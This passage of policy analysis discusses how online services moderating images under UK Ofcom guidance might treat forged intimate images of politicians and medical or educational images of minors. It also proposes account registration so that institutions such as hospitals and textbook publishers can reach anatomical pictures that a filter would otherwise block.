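Ofcom tells services that humour in poor taste is not necessarily unlawful and that political speech needs particularly careful consideration. That advice concerns threats and abuse, and it doesn't apply easily to forged nudes. A realistic sexual image of the minister can humiliate even when everybody knows it is fake, so the presumption for intimate images fits this case better than the "both" rule for satire.

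### Medical and educational images

A photograph of a child's rash and a textbook illustration of puberty can both show a naked minor without being sexual. Their purpose, rather than the child's exact age, distinguishes them from sexual images. A service therefore needs a rule that applies only when the person looks under 18 and the picture is sexual.

US law treats a work's value differently in obscenity and child pornography cases. A medical book with explicit pictures is not obscene, because it has scientific value, but Slocum cites a federal appeals ruling that serious value is no defence to a child pornography charge. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a journalist's photograph of a soldier sexually abusing a child in a war zone, which may not be obscene but records the abuse of a real child.

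A service could adapt Ofcom's guidance on terrorism to doubtful pictures. Under that guidance, when a closed group shares material that would help a terrorist, a service can infer a reasonable excuse if it has positive evidence that the purpose is journalism or academic research and that only people with that purpose have access. Without such evidence, it can treat the material as illegal. A hospital or textbook publisher could register its accounts with similar evidence and get anatomical pictures that the filter would block for anonymous users. Registration should not give access to sexually explicit pictures of apparent children, which a textbook does not need.
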